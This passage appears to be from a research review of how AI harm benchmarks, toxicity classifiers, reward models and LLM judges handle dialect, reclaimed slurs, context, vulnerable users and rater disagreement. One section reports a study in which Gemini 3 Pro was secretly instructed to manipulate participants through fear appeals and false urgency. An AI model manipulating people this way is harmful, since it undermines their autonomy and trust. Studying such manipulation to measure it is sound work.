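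Newer tests suggest the dialect problem has not gone away. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier. On average, it scored African American English 1.8 times as high as standard American English for toxicity and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate". These averages can also reflect differences in what the texts say, so dialect may not account for the whole gap.

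*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models, which developers use during training to predict which answers people will prefer. The models were 4% less accurate on African American English than on mainstream white English, and often gave the dialect lower scores. A biased reward model can steer a chatbot away from African American English before any benchmark tests the chatbot. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that filters for training data also remove a disproportionate share of text in the dialect.

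Reclaimed slurs are even harder to judge, because their meaning depends partly on who is speaking. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, collected 300 social media posts containing one of three slurs that some Black people, LGBTQ people or women have reclaimed. Members of those communities said whether they would report each post as hate speech if its author belonged to the group, and if the author did not. For two of the three slurs, Perspective's scores were closer to the answers that assumed an author outside the group. The members also disagreed a great deal with each other, with agreement scores (alpha) from 0.06 to 0.21.

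*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, November 2026) reported how eight newer systems handled the same posts. Four were general language models, including GPT-4o, and four were built for moderation, including Llama Guard 3. None reliably agreed with the community members, and all did worst on the slur that Black communities have reclaimed. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed models' stated reasons more than their verdicts.

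This comparison is somewhat unfair to the systems. The people who provided the reference labels were asked to assume that the author was an insider, and the basic prompt gave the systems no surrounding context. The systems also did worst on the slur with the lowest human agreement (0.06), so there was little consensus for them to match. Most of the eight systems date from 2024, and the strongest current models might do better.

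Hartmann and colleagues describe two further errors by Perspective. It labelled counterspeech as hateful, and it missed implicit hate, which requires background knowledge to recognise. Rauh and colleagues give the example of "international bankers", a phrase that some people use to hint at antisemitic conspiracy theories. Reliance on individual words could explain both errors, since counterspeech often repeats the insult it argues against, while implicit hate contains no hateful word.

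Most of this research concerns posts written by people, but harm benchmarks grade text written by models. Rauh and colleagues point out that a model can never be an in-group speaker, so users may reject a reclaimed slur from a chatbot even if it claims to belong to the group. Labelling the slur harmful might therefore be right for a chatbot but wrong for a person. However, people also have their own writing translated, summarised and edited by models. If a gay man's joke contains a reclaimed slur, a model that translates it faithfully should not score worse than one that removes the slur.

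### Does it help to describe the setting?

An obvious remedy is to tell the scorer who is speaking and why. People do use such information. *CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) adds descriptions of the setting to harmful-looking requests. The descriptions are based on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that judges a flow of information by the norms of the situation. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page, the benchmark has 450 requests, each with one safe and one unsafe context, and about 21 people judged each combination of request and context.

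Context changed people's judgements significantly (p < 0.0001). Models often disagreed with people, and commercial models did so especially in the safe contexts. The contexts were written to be clearly safe or unsafe, so the result shows that context can change a judgement, but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

LLM judges are less responsive to context. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. Explaining recent slang or events in English prompts raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06. Similar explanations of local terms in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese prompts did not consistently help, probably because most judges could already interpret the terms.

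Changing the rules worked less well. One altered policy classified any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another classified even neutral information about a sensitive subject as unsafe. On the multilingual prompts, the judges needed to change more than 15% of their verdicts to follow the new policies, but they changed about 5%.

The judges could follow unusual instructions in other circumstances, and most had no trouble applying a policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. When Alloula and colleagues kept the altered definitions but replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2", the judges adapted more than twice as well. This suggests that they could apply the definitions but defaulted to what they had learned about safety in training. A news organisation that writes its own policy for reports on violence may therefore get scores that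 largely reflect an AI company's policy. Neutral labels are easy to try, though a judge that adapts more easily may also be easier to mislead.

### The same answer for different users

The harm from personal advice depends on who follows it. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) defines a user-specific unsafe response as one that is safe for the general population but puts a particular group of users at risk. Advice to skip breakfast and lunch may be harmless for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone who takes insulin.

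Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, measured how much this matters for health and financial advice. They put 48 questions without any personal details to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in the two fields invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, taking into account factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. OpenAI's o3 then rated the same answers for a generic user and for each client, from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). The approximate ratings were:

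| User's vulnerability | Generic user | Health advice, with profile | Financial advice, with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 5 to 6 | 5 to 6 |
| Medium | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| High | 5 | 3 | 3 |

For the most vulnerable users, the rating fell from "safe" to "somewhat unsafe" even though the answer was identical. Ratings for low-vulnerability users stayed the same or rose, so the judge did not lower its rating every time it received a profile. It may still have reacted to any mention of illness or debt, relevant to the question or not. No human experts checked the ratings, so the direction of the change is more credible than its size.

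The models had not been given the profiles either, so a 3 does not necessarily mean that a model ignored relevant information. In a second study, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five personal facts to each question. They ranked the facts in two ways, by how relevant professionals considered them to safety and by how likely regular users said they would be to mention them. Ratings for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, but remained about a point below the ratings for a generic user. The choice of ranking made no significant difference, because users and professionals had mostly chosen the same facts.

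A good adviser would ask about the missing facts. But 68% of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed use isolated, single-turn exchanges, so a model that replied "Do you take any medication?" would be scored on that question alone. Longer inputs can change results too. Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), who built the LongSafety benchmark, found that models that are safe with short texts are not necessarily safe with long ones.

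Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark about American teenagers' mental health, in which some risks emerge only indirectly or over several turns. Their LLM judge gave exactly the same rating as an expert on 77% of 30 sampled items. Most disagreements arose where the expert inferred a meaning beyond the teenager's literal words.

### Manipulation that works and manipulation that doesn't

A test made of prompts can record what a model writes, but manipulation also depends on how a person responds. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, March 2026) therefore measured effects on people. The study had 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, and covered public policy, finance and health.

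Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, for example about a policy or a choice between two food supplements. One group then read cards with one-sided arguments. The others had a conversation of at least five turns with Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side and, depending on the version, either to use manipulative techniques or not to deceive. Afterwards participants gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus payment. The funds, supplements and charities were fictional, and the researchers explained this at the end.

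Akbulut and colleagues measure a model's propensity to manipulate separately from its efficacy. Propensity is the share of the model's replies that contain at least one of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. Efficacy is how much more often people change their beliefs or behaviour after talking to the model than after reading the cards.

In the public policy conversations, an LLM judge found manipulative cues in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was not. A benchmark that counted such replies would rate the manipulative version as more than three times as harmful. Yet both versions changed people's opinions more than the cards did, and the two versions did not differ significantly from each other. In finance, the manipulative version was better at strengthening opinions people already held, but not at reversing them. In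 health, it reversed more opinions than the other version or the cards did.

Some cues may even have backfired. People were less likely to move towards the model's position after conversations in which it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to after conversations in which it disparaged an opposing group. These are correlations, uncorrected for multiple tests, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

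The measure of efficacy also counts people who changed their minds because of a good argument, so it can't show how much of the change was due to manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call it "persuasive efficacy". They regard manipulation as a harm in itself, whether or not it succeeds, so low efficacy doesn't make an attempt acceptable. The legal standard may be narrower. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, which a count of manipulative replies can't establish.

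Outcomes also differed by country, especially between India and the other two. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results from one region may not apply in another. That caution is sensible, but their test compared how often people in each country changed their minds or acted, not how much the model added to the effect of the cards. Indian participants might have been more willing to sign a petition whatever they had read. Comparing the model's added effect in each country would settle this.

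### The price of context

Each fact added to a user's description multiplies the number of cases to test. Kempermann and colleagues described each user by 14 facts. If each fact had only two possible values, there would be 16,384 different users, and every question would need a rating for each one. Trials with people cost even more. Google DeepMind could pay for 10,101 participants, but a university group could hardly do so for every new model. Prompt tests remain the practical way to check a model every week, with trials reserved for harms that depend on people's reactions.

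Privacy is a more serious objection. Realistic tests need real conversations, which reveal people's illnesses, debts and family quarrels. Invented profiles avoid this during testing, but a model that needs personal facts to give safe advice will have to obtain them from its users. To judge a reclaimed slur, a scorer would need to know or guess the writer's race or sexuality. In a country where gay sex is a crime, a record of the writer's presumed sexuality could harm them more than a wrongly flagged post would.

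Context can also make a model less safe. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) warns that a user's background can lead a model to treat a harmful request as legitimate. Users can also lie about their background, so a test that rewards models for accepting every user's claim to be a nurse would reward them for helping impostors.

A benchmark can avoid these objections by testing a few settings instead of collecting everything about everyone. Its makers can place each sensitive request in two or three invented settings, including one with a false claim about the user, and check whether the verdict changes when it should. When testing advice, Kempermann and colleagues recommend prioritizing highly vulnerable users in high-stakes situations, where a score for the average user is most misleading.

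## How much do people disagree about harm, and why?

Researchers usually check a scorer against labels from three to five people per item and treat the majority label as correct. With so few raters, a two-to-one split could mean that one person was careless or that a third of the public holds a different view. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) has enough ratings per item to show how large such minorities are.

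Aroyo and colleagues used conversations in which people had tried to provoke a Google chatbot into unsafe replies. In the most densely rated part of the dataset, 123 people in the United States judged the chatbot's last reply in each of 350 conversations. They dropped 19 of these raters for careless work, such as giving every conversation the same label. That left 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial raters. A second part has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from people in the United States and India.

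For the 350 conversations, each rater answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. A single "yes" counted as an unsafe verdict. About 60% of verdicts were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. Because one "yes" was enough, a rater who wrongly answered "yes" to each question 2% of the time would call 28% of harmless replies unsafe. The rule also gives different objections the same verdict, since one rater may flag a reply for promoting a brand and another for inciting hatred.

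Safety specialists labelled the same conversations and disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of them. In most of these cases, the specialists judged the conversation unsafe and the majority judged it safe.

### One reply, 104 verdicts

In one conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report that 61 of the 104 raters called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among White raters, 36% called it unsafe, compared with 70% of Black raters.

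Homan and colleagues suggest that generations of racist violence have made Black Americans more sensitive to mentions of lynching. That is plausible, but White raters also appear to have been the exception. The percentages correspond to 9 White and 16 Black raters who answered "unsafe", which leaves 36 of the other 56 raters (64%) who gave the same answer.

One conversation is weak evidence that the groups differ. With 25 people in one group and 23 in the other, a gap this wide would arise by chance about one time in forty, so several of the 350 conversations might show such a gap even if race made no difference. Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration and based their conclusions on the whole dataset.

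### Separating groups, individuals and conversations

Simply comparing group averages would be misleading, because the groups rated different sets of conversations and because one very strict person can contribute hundreds of strict verdicts. The full dataset has only ten Indigenous raters, so one such person could make the whole group look strict.

Homan and colleagues used a multilevel model, which estimates these influences together:

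leaning towards "unsafe" = baseline + group effects + rater's own strictness + conversation's severity + chance

Two cut-off points on this scale divide the leanings into safe, unsure and unsafe verdicts. The model assumes that the raters' strictness and the conversations' severity each follow a bell curve. A group effect therefore stands out only if many members of the group lean the same way. The Bayesian form of the model gives a range of plausible values for each effect. Combined identities have their own terms, so the effect of being an East Asian woman can differ from the sum of the effects of being East Asian and being a woman.

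The analysis covered 101,286 verdicts by 252 people on 1,340 conversations. East Asian women's odds of giving a harsher verdict were 0.47 times what the separate effects of ethnicity and gender predict (95% interval 0.23 to 0.93). For South Asian women, the odds were 1.56 times the prediction, but the interval of 0.87 to 2.83 includes 1, which would mean no extra effect, so the evidence that they were stricter than predicted is weaker.

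In Homan and colleagues' simpler model, which has no terms that combine rater characteristics, South Asian raters had about three times the odds of White raters of giving a harsher verdict, and East Asian raters had about half. This doesn't support the paper's conclusion that race affects ratings only in combination with other characteristics. The model with combined terms can't rule out an overall effect of race either, because its figure for race alone mainly describes college-educated men in the first round of ratings. Neither model has a term for country, and many of the South Asian raters probably lived in India, so some of their strictness may reflect where they live.

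The model's estimates also suggest that some groups react more strongly to severe content. Indigenous raters' estimated chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose from 20% when experts considered it benign to 53% when they considered it extreme, while White raters' chance rose by 11 percentage points. This result needs a larger sample, because there were only ten Indigenous raters and they came from peoples as different as Native Hawaiians and Indigenous Mexicans. Younger raters were stricter overall, according to the estimates, although one passage in the study says the opposite. The pattern reversed on the lynching-tree reply, which 67% of the oldest group called unsafe, compared with 55% of the youngest.

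Most of the variation between raters was within groups. Adding all the group terms to the model lowered its measure of how much individual strictness varies only from 2.33 to 2.25. Race, age, gender and education are therefore poor predictors of how strict a person will be.

### Why group differences can look small

Other analyses also find that demographics predict little. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.24 for the 350 conversations and describes the demographic signal as weak. The strongest predictor, race, had a coefficient of 0.56, compared with 1.35 to 2.53 for the strongest predictors in four other datasets on subjects such as politeness and toxicity. But Xu and colleagues included all 123 raters, and the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had dropped for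 careless work probably lowered the agreement.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people score the harmfulness of 150 requests from 0 to 100. Many of the requests were borderline, such as a question about which objects academic studies mention most often in cases of self-harm. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Features of the requests, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27.3%. People who had experienced more toxicity online gave higher scores, and more educated people gave lower ones. The procedure for selecting predictors did not pick race as a predictor on its own.

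These results are compatible with the split over the lynching tree, because a large difference on a few items nearly disappears in an average over many. Suppose 70% of one group and 36% of another flag each of 10 conversations, and both groups flag 90 others at the same rate. The average gap across all 100 conversations is 3.4 percentage points. If the two groups' percentages were swapped on five of the ten, the average gap would be zero.

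Group membership can explain little of the variation in verdicts even on an item that clearly divides two groups. Among the 48 Black and White raters of the lynching-tree reply, race accounts for about 11% of the variation, because raters of the same race also disagreed. More than a third of the White raters called the reply unsafe, and almost a third of the Black raters did not.

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) shows how concentrated such splits can be in ratings of AI-generated images. For its dataset, DIVE, 637 raters in 30 groups that combined age, gender and ethnicity scored 1,000 images together with the prompts that had produced them. Overall agreement was again 0.24, although the researchers had favoured images that divided trained raters, which probably lowered it. Average differences between groups were small. A Black rater had a 57% chance of giving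 a higher score than a White rater, where 50% would mean no difference.

Rastogi and colleagues then simulated ordinary panels of five raters. Panels of only Black, only Latino or only South Asian raters would each have flagged 24 to 28 of the 450 images in the bias category that panels of everyone else would probably have passed. These images are about 6% of the category, too few to change an average much, but a benchmark that relied on the other panels would label them all safe.

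DIVE also shows why balancing raters by age and ethnicity separately may not be enough. Rastogi and colleagues used an index from Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*:

group association = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

An index of 1 means that a group's members agree with each other no more than with outsiders. To test whether a higher value could be due to chance, researchers shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters many times and recalculate the index each time. The index was 1.04 for Generation Z and 1.12 for Black raters, but 1.39 for Black members of Generation Z. For Black raters aged 44 and over, it was 1.06. Members of a group can still disagree considerably when the index is 1.39. If their agreement with outsiders were 0.24, their agreement with each other would be only 0.33.

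The size of a group difference also depends on whether raters are asked about their own reactions or other people's. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same study, reports average harm scores on a scale from 0 to 4. When asked how harmful they found an image themselves, Black raters averaged 1.20 and White raters 0.77. When asked how harmful other people would find it, Black raters averaged 1.35 and White raters 1.15, so the gap shrank by more than half.

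There is less evidence on native language and labelling experience. In *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses*, Candello, Azmat and colleagues (2025) asked 57 employees of one company to choose between AI answers and versions that another model had rewritten to remove harm. The abstract says that both factors significantly influenced the evaluations, but neither had a significant effect on choices overall. Native English speakers chose the rewritten answer 69% of the time, compared with 64% for everyone else. On the questions about fairness, however, non-native speakers were much less likely to choose the rewritten answer. The result for labelling experience is hard to trust because the paper reports only six experienced participants, but the number of answers it attributes to them would require 35.

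### Five causes of disagreement

People disagree about harm for several reasons, which call for different responses. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish three causes and recommend a response to each: quality control for mistakes in carrying out the task, clearer wording for ambiguous policies, and deliberation about how to include different perspectives when values differ. Missing context and different thresholds are also worth separating. The raters of the lynching-tree reply in the table are invented.

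| Cause | How it could divide two raters | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | One clicks the wrong answer | The rater gives a different verdict the second time |
| Unclear instructions | One judges only the reply, the other judges the user's words too | Verdicts converge when the instructions say what to judge |
| Missing context | One imagines a visit to a memorial, the other a threat | Verdicts converge when both know the user's purpose |
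| Different thresholds | Both find the reply callous, but only one thinks it is bad enough to flag | On a graded scale, they rank replies alike but give different scores |
| Different values | One thinks a chatbot must object to talk of lynching, the other thinks it need only avoid encouraging violence | They still rank replies differently after clearer instructions and context, and give opposing reasons |

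Asking raters to judge the same items twice helps estimate how much disagreement comes from random mistakes. Suppose raters reverse 12% of their own verdicts a month later, while two different raters disagree on 35% of items. If random mistakes were the only cause, two raters would disagree with each other about as often as one rater reverses her own verdicts, so mistakes alone can't explain the 35%. The comparison is imperfect because remembering earlier verdicts can make raters look more consistent than they are, and some reversals are sincere changes of mind.

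Without such a baseline, it is hard to remove careless raters fairly. Homan and colleagues looked for raters who worked unusually fast or slowly, gave the same answer repeatedly, or disagreed with others unusually often. They checked suspicious cases by hand before removing anyone, but a sincere dissenter can look careless because they also disagree often. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere beliefs from noise needs more work. Thirteen people took part in both of the first two rounds, which used the same 990 conversations, so the data may already allow a small test of how consistently people rate the same conversations.

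Graded scores help to separate differences in raters' thresholds for harm from differences in their values. If one rater scores three replies 20, 40 and 60 and another scores them 40, 60 and 80, they rank the replies identically but would disagree about the second one with a cut-off at 50. The multilevel model's term for each rater's strictness captures this kind of difference, but not the disagreement between two raters who are equally strict on average and object to different replies.

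Revised instructions are a useful test, but higher agreement may not mean that raters accept the new rule. If they are told to count changing the subject as a safe reply, they may start to agree because they are following the rule, even if half of them think it is wrong. Oesterling and colleagues make the related point that clarifying a policy often means choosing between values. To find out whether raters accept a rule, researchers also have to ask them for their own opinions or written reasons.

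*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) offers some evidence that people disagree partly because texts and instructions are unclear. Across 14 labelling studies, language models disagreed with people mostly on texts that people also disagreed about, and the models disagreed more with one another on those texts. The paper attributes much of this to ambiguity in the texts or the labelling rules. However, disputes over values could produce the same pattern, because models learn from writers on both sides.

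Training raters doesn't necessarily remove the disagreement. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts who judged the safety of AI answers about mental health disagreed because they worked from different professional frameworks and norms. A larger panel of experts would measure that disagreement more precisely but wouldn't resolve it.

### Inferring a rater's rules from the verdicts

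Written explanations take time, and people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues therefore tried to infer each rater's personal safety policy from the verdicts alone. A language model helps list concepts, such as "mention of a weapon" or "the chatbot changes the subject", and software marks which ones appear in each text. For each rater, an algorithm searches for a short set of rules that reproduces the verdicts. One rule might be "unsafe if the user makes a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject". Any text that matches no rule counts as safe. Researchers can then compare two raters' rules directly.

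Oesterling and colleagues first tried the method on five language models acting as raters. On answers about drugs, weapons and banned substances, every pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of items, even though such harms are relatively overt. The original datasets had no detailed labelling guidelines, so some of these disagreements may come from different readings of "unsafe". The researchers estimate that relabelling one dataset with different people could change 3,000 to 6,000 labels, but they extrapolated this from the models' disagreements and did not test it with people.

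As a check, the researchers told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the inferred rules correctly reflected this difference. The rules were less complete for the five ordinary models. Depending on the model, they matched 71% to 83% of its verdicts and caught 47% to 78% of the items it had called unsafe. A rater may therefore use a rule that is missing from its inferred policy.

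Applying the method to the 350 conversations showed that some raters had simply misread the task. They marked conversations unsafe because of what the user had said, although they had been told to judge only the chatbot's reply. The method also revealed two gaps in the policy. Some raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging a harmful remark, and others objected when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The specialists had labelled such replies safe, but the policy was unclear about how to treat them.

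A few differences between groups looked more like differences in values. When a user insisted that the Earth is flat, the chatbot responded warmly and changed the subject to Mount Everest. Most Millennial raters considered the reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated raters labelled this unsafe, while those with less education labelled it safe.

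Oesterling and colleagues caution that their method shows what raters disagree about but not why. The Millennials may think misinformation is especially dangerous, or they may expect a chatbot to correct its users. Either view would lead to the same verdict on the flat-Earth reply. A second conversation, in which the chatbot politely lets a harmless error pass, could help distinguish between these explanations.

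## How should a score treat items on which people disagree?

When raters disagree, the method a benchmark uses to combine their verdicts into one score can decide which model looks safer. Suppose a large panel judges ten answers from each of two models. For model A, 40% of the raters judge each answer unsafe. For model B, 60% judge three of the answers unsafe, and nobody objects to the other seven. If the benchmark labels each answer by majority vote, model A looks safer because it has no unsafe answers and model B has three. If the benchmark averages all the verdicts, model B looks safer because only 18% of its ratings are "unsafe", compared with 40% for model A.

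If a benchmark labels each answer by majority vote, model A's unsafe rate is 0% and model B's is 30%. If it instead averages the share of raters who object to each answer, A scores 40% and B scores 18%, so the ranking reverses.

Neither figure shows who objects. Suppose A's answers are all jokes about Muslims, and the 40% who object are the panel's Muslim members. B's three disputed answers are about something else, and 60% of the Muslim raters and 60% of the other raters object to them.

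| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0% | 30% |
| Average of all verdicts | 40% | 18% |
| Average among Muslim raters | 100% | 18% |
| Average among other raters | 0% | 18% |
| Majority label among Muslim raters | 100% | 30% |
| Typical jury of 11 with 5 Muslims | 0% | 30% |
| Typical jury of 11 with 6 Muslims | 100% | 30% |
| Dropping answers with less than 75% agreement | No answers left | 0% of 7 answers |

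All the rows use the same opinions, but changing who holds one seat on the jury moves A's score from 0% to 100%. The average also depends on who sits on the panel. In a country where Muslims are 5% of the population, a representative panel would give A an average of 5%, and A would again look safer than B.

The majority figures hold only when many people rate each answer. With five random raters per answer, at least three would object to a given answer from A 32% of the time, and to a given disputed answer from B 68% of the time. The expected unsafe rates are then 32% for A and 20% for B, so A looks worse even under majority rule. The two rates are about equal with 13 raters per answer, far more than most benchmarks use.

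### What each rule assumes and hides

| Rule | What it assumes | What it hides | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | One verdict is right, and most raters find it | Any minority, however large or consistent | Disagreement comes mostly from slips |
| Label distribution | Every rater's view counts equally | Who objects, and why | Estimating how many people will object |
| Score per group | These are the groups that matter | Disagreement within each group | Checking whether a model is worse for some people |
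| Most affected group's verdict | The people targeted judge the harm best | Other people's objections | Insults and stereotypes about an identifiable group |
| Chosen jury | Whoever fills the seats can justify the choice | What another jury would have decided | A service with a known community |
| Dropping disputed items | Disputed items are faulty items | The hardest cases | Testing a scorer on clear cases |
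| Written policy | The policy's authors drew the line in the right place | Objections to the policy | Enforcing a law or a company's rules |

Wan, Kim and Kang (2023), in *Everyone's Voice Matters*, say the usual ways to handle disagreement are to take the majority label or drop the disputed items. One of their examples is a post that presents feminism and contraception as parts of a plot to shrink the population. Two raters called it inoffensive and one called it offensive, so its label is "inoffensive", but replacing one rater could have reversed the label.

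A scorer can look much better when researchers test it only against majority labels. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites a test of toxicity classifiers on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Performance fell from 0.95 to 0.73 when the researchers properly accounted for raters who disagreed with the majority.

In PluriHarms, the study in which 100 people rated each request, Li and colleagues found the most disagreement about requests designed to have medium to fairly high levels of harm. Dropping disputed items would therefore leave the test comparing obvious crimes with obviously innocent questions. In the worked example, it also rewards a model that divides people with every answer, because none of its answers are scored.

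A label distribution records how people split on an item, and researchers can check a scorer against it directly. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on predicting human disagreement. For labels without an order, the competition used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the gaps between predicted and actual shares. If people split 60 to 40 on an answer and a scorer predicts 90 to 10, the distance is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, although a check against the majority label would count the scorer as correct. For ordered scales, it used the Wasserstein distance, which also takes into account how far apart the labels are. The competition covered tasks such as detecting irony and sarcasm, so its results don't show how well models predict disagreement about harm.

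A classifier's score can't replace the distribution of raters' judgments. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective's scores don't correspond to agreement among raters, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of people would find a comment toxic.

Even when ratings come from real people, their distribution depends on how researchers ask for them. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) note that a rater may find both "safe" and "unsafe" reasonable but have to pick one. Suppose 30% of raters think only "unsafe" is reasonable, 30% think only "safe" is, and 40% would accept either. The share who answer "unsafe" could range from 30% to 70%, depending on which label the last group picks. Letting raters select every label they consider reasonable avoids this problem.

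Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity. By their measure, the judge selected by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one they selected by allowing for several reasonable answers. They also stress that what share of people must object before an answer counts as toxic is a policy decision. With a threshold of 50%, none of model A's ten answers counts as unsafe, but with a threshold of 33%, all of them do.

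### Opinions or a policy

Before choosing how to score disagreement, a benchmark's makers have to decide what they are asking raters to do. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two approaches in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In descriptive labelling, raters report their own views, as in a survey. In prescriptive labelling, they apply someone else's policy, whether or not they agree with it.

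To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends the idea of Cohen's kappa to more than two raters.

| What the raters received | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
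| A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Raters given a short definition agreed with each other no more than raters who gave their own opinions, and similar posts caused disagreement within both groups. Many datasets give raters little more than a short definition, so their labels may be opinions even if the datasets' makers describe them as applications of a standard. The kappa of 0.78 shows that people can apply detailed guidelines consistently, but raters could agree just as much when applying a bad policy.

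Benchmark makers have to decide whether raters should apply a policy or give their own views, because the same disagreement calls for opposite responses in the two cases. If 40% of raters call an answer unsafe while applying a policy, some have made mistakes or the policy is unclear, so the makers should retrain the raters or rewrite the policy. If the raters are giving their own views, the 40% is the result, and retraining them until they agree would erase it. Röttger and colleagues warn that datasets built without making this choice neither survey opinion properly nor apply a single standard.

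The choice also determines what a check on an LLM judge can show. If the judge applies a written policy while people give their personal opinions, kappa may be low because people disagree with the policy, even if the judge applies it perfectly. A benchmark can collect both kinds of label if it asks raters two separate questions. Differences between the answers then show where the policy departs from opinion.

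Rastogi and colleagues compared raters trained in safety policy with a demographically balanced panel on DIVE, the dataset of AI-generated images. A majority of the trained raters judged 24% of the images unsafe. They missed many images in the bias category that the panel considered harmful, but fewer violent or sexually explicit ones. Part of the gap may come from the reference labels, which used the higher of each person's two ratings, for harm to themselves and for harm to others. Rastogi and colleagues also had no demographic data on the trained raters, so they couldn't tell whether the policy or the raters' backgrounds explained the difference.

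### Choosing the jury

Gordon and colleagues designed jury learning to make the choice of raters explicit. Their model learns from a dataset in which each label is linked to the person who gave it. A user, such as a website's moderator, then sets a jury's composition, for example six women and six men, split evenly between four ethnic groups. The system draws raters from the dataset who match that composition, predicts how each would judge a new comment, and combines the predictions. It repeats this process many times and reports the median result. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision.

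Eighteen moderators of online communities tried the system. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the juries the original dataset would have produced. The new juries changed 14% of the classifications. The choice of jurors therefore affects the classifications, but this result can't show that the changed ones were better, because there was no agreed right answer to compare them with.

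The jurors never see the new comment, so the verdict depends on how well the system predicts their ratings. Its average error for individual raters was 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gives one verdict for everybody. The results were less favourable when Xu and colleagues later tested jury learning on five datasets against other methods, including their own, which processes a rating differently depending on the rater's demographics. Jury learning often came second but did much worse on a large toxicity dataset. On the 350 chatbot conversations with 123 raters each, a fine-tuned Llama model did best, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the weak influence of demographics on those ratings.

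A person's past ratings predict how they will rate new items better than their demographics do. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) found that training models on raters' age, gender, race and education did not significantly improve predictions of their individual ratings, while training on their own past ratings helped by a relatively large margin. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5 one person's ratings of 100 requests and asked it to predict the same person's ratings of 50 other requests. The average error was 0.195 on a scale from 0 to 1. When GPT-5 received the average ratings of all 100 people instead, the error was 0.256, while random guessing gave 0.386.

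Short written summaries of a person's values worked less well than the person's ratings. With GPT-4.1, the error was 0.233 using a summary and 0.196 using the ratings. So a good model of a juror needs many ratings from that juror, and it can't represent communities that nobody has surveyed.

### Simulated raters

A cheaper approach is to have a language model rate answers as if it were, say, a Black woman in her fifties. Xu and colleagues tried this with four models. The best, Llama 3.3 70B, had an average error of 0.49 on the 350 conversations, which people had rated from 1 to 3, compared with 0.83 for always predicting the average rating. But Llama did worse than always predicting the average when it rated the politeness of emails and the quality of doctors' communication.

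Rastogi and colleagues found that a small Gemma model's ratings of images barely correlated with people's (0.02). Telling the model which demographic group to represent raised the correlation to only 0.23, and adding examples of ratings didn't raise it further. A larger model might do better.

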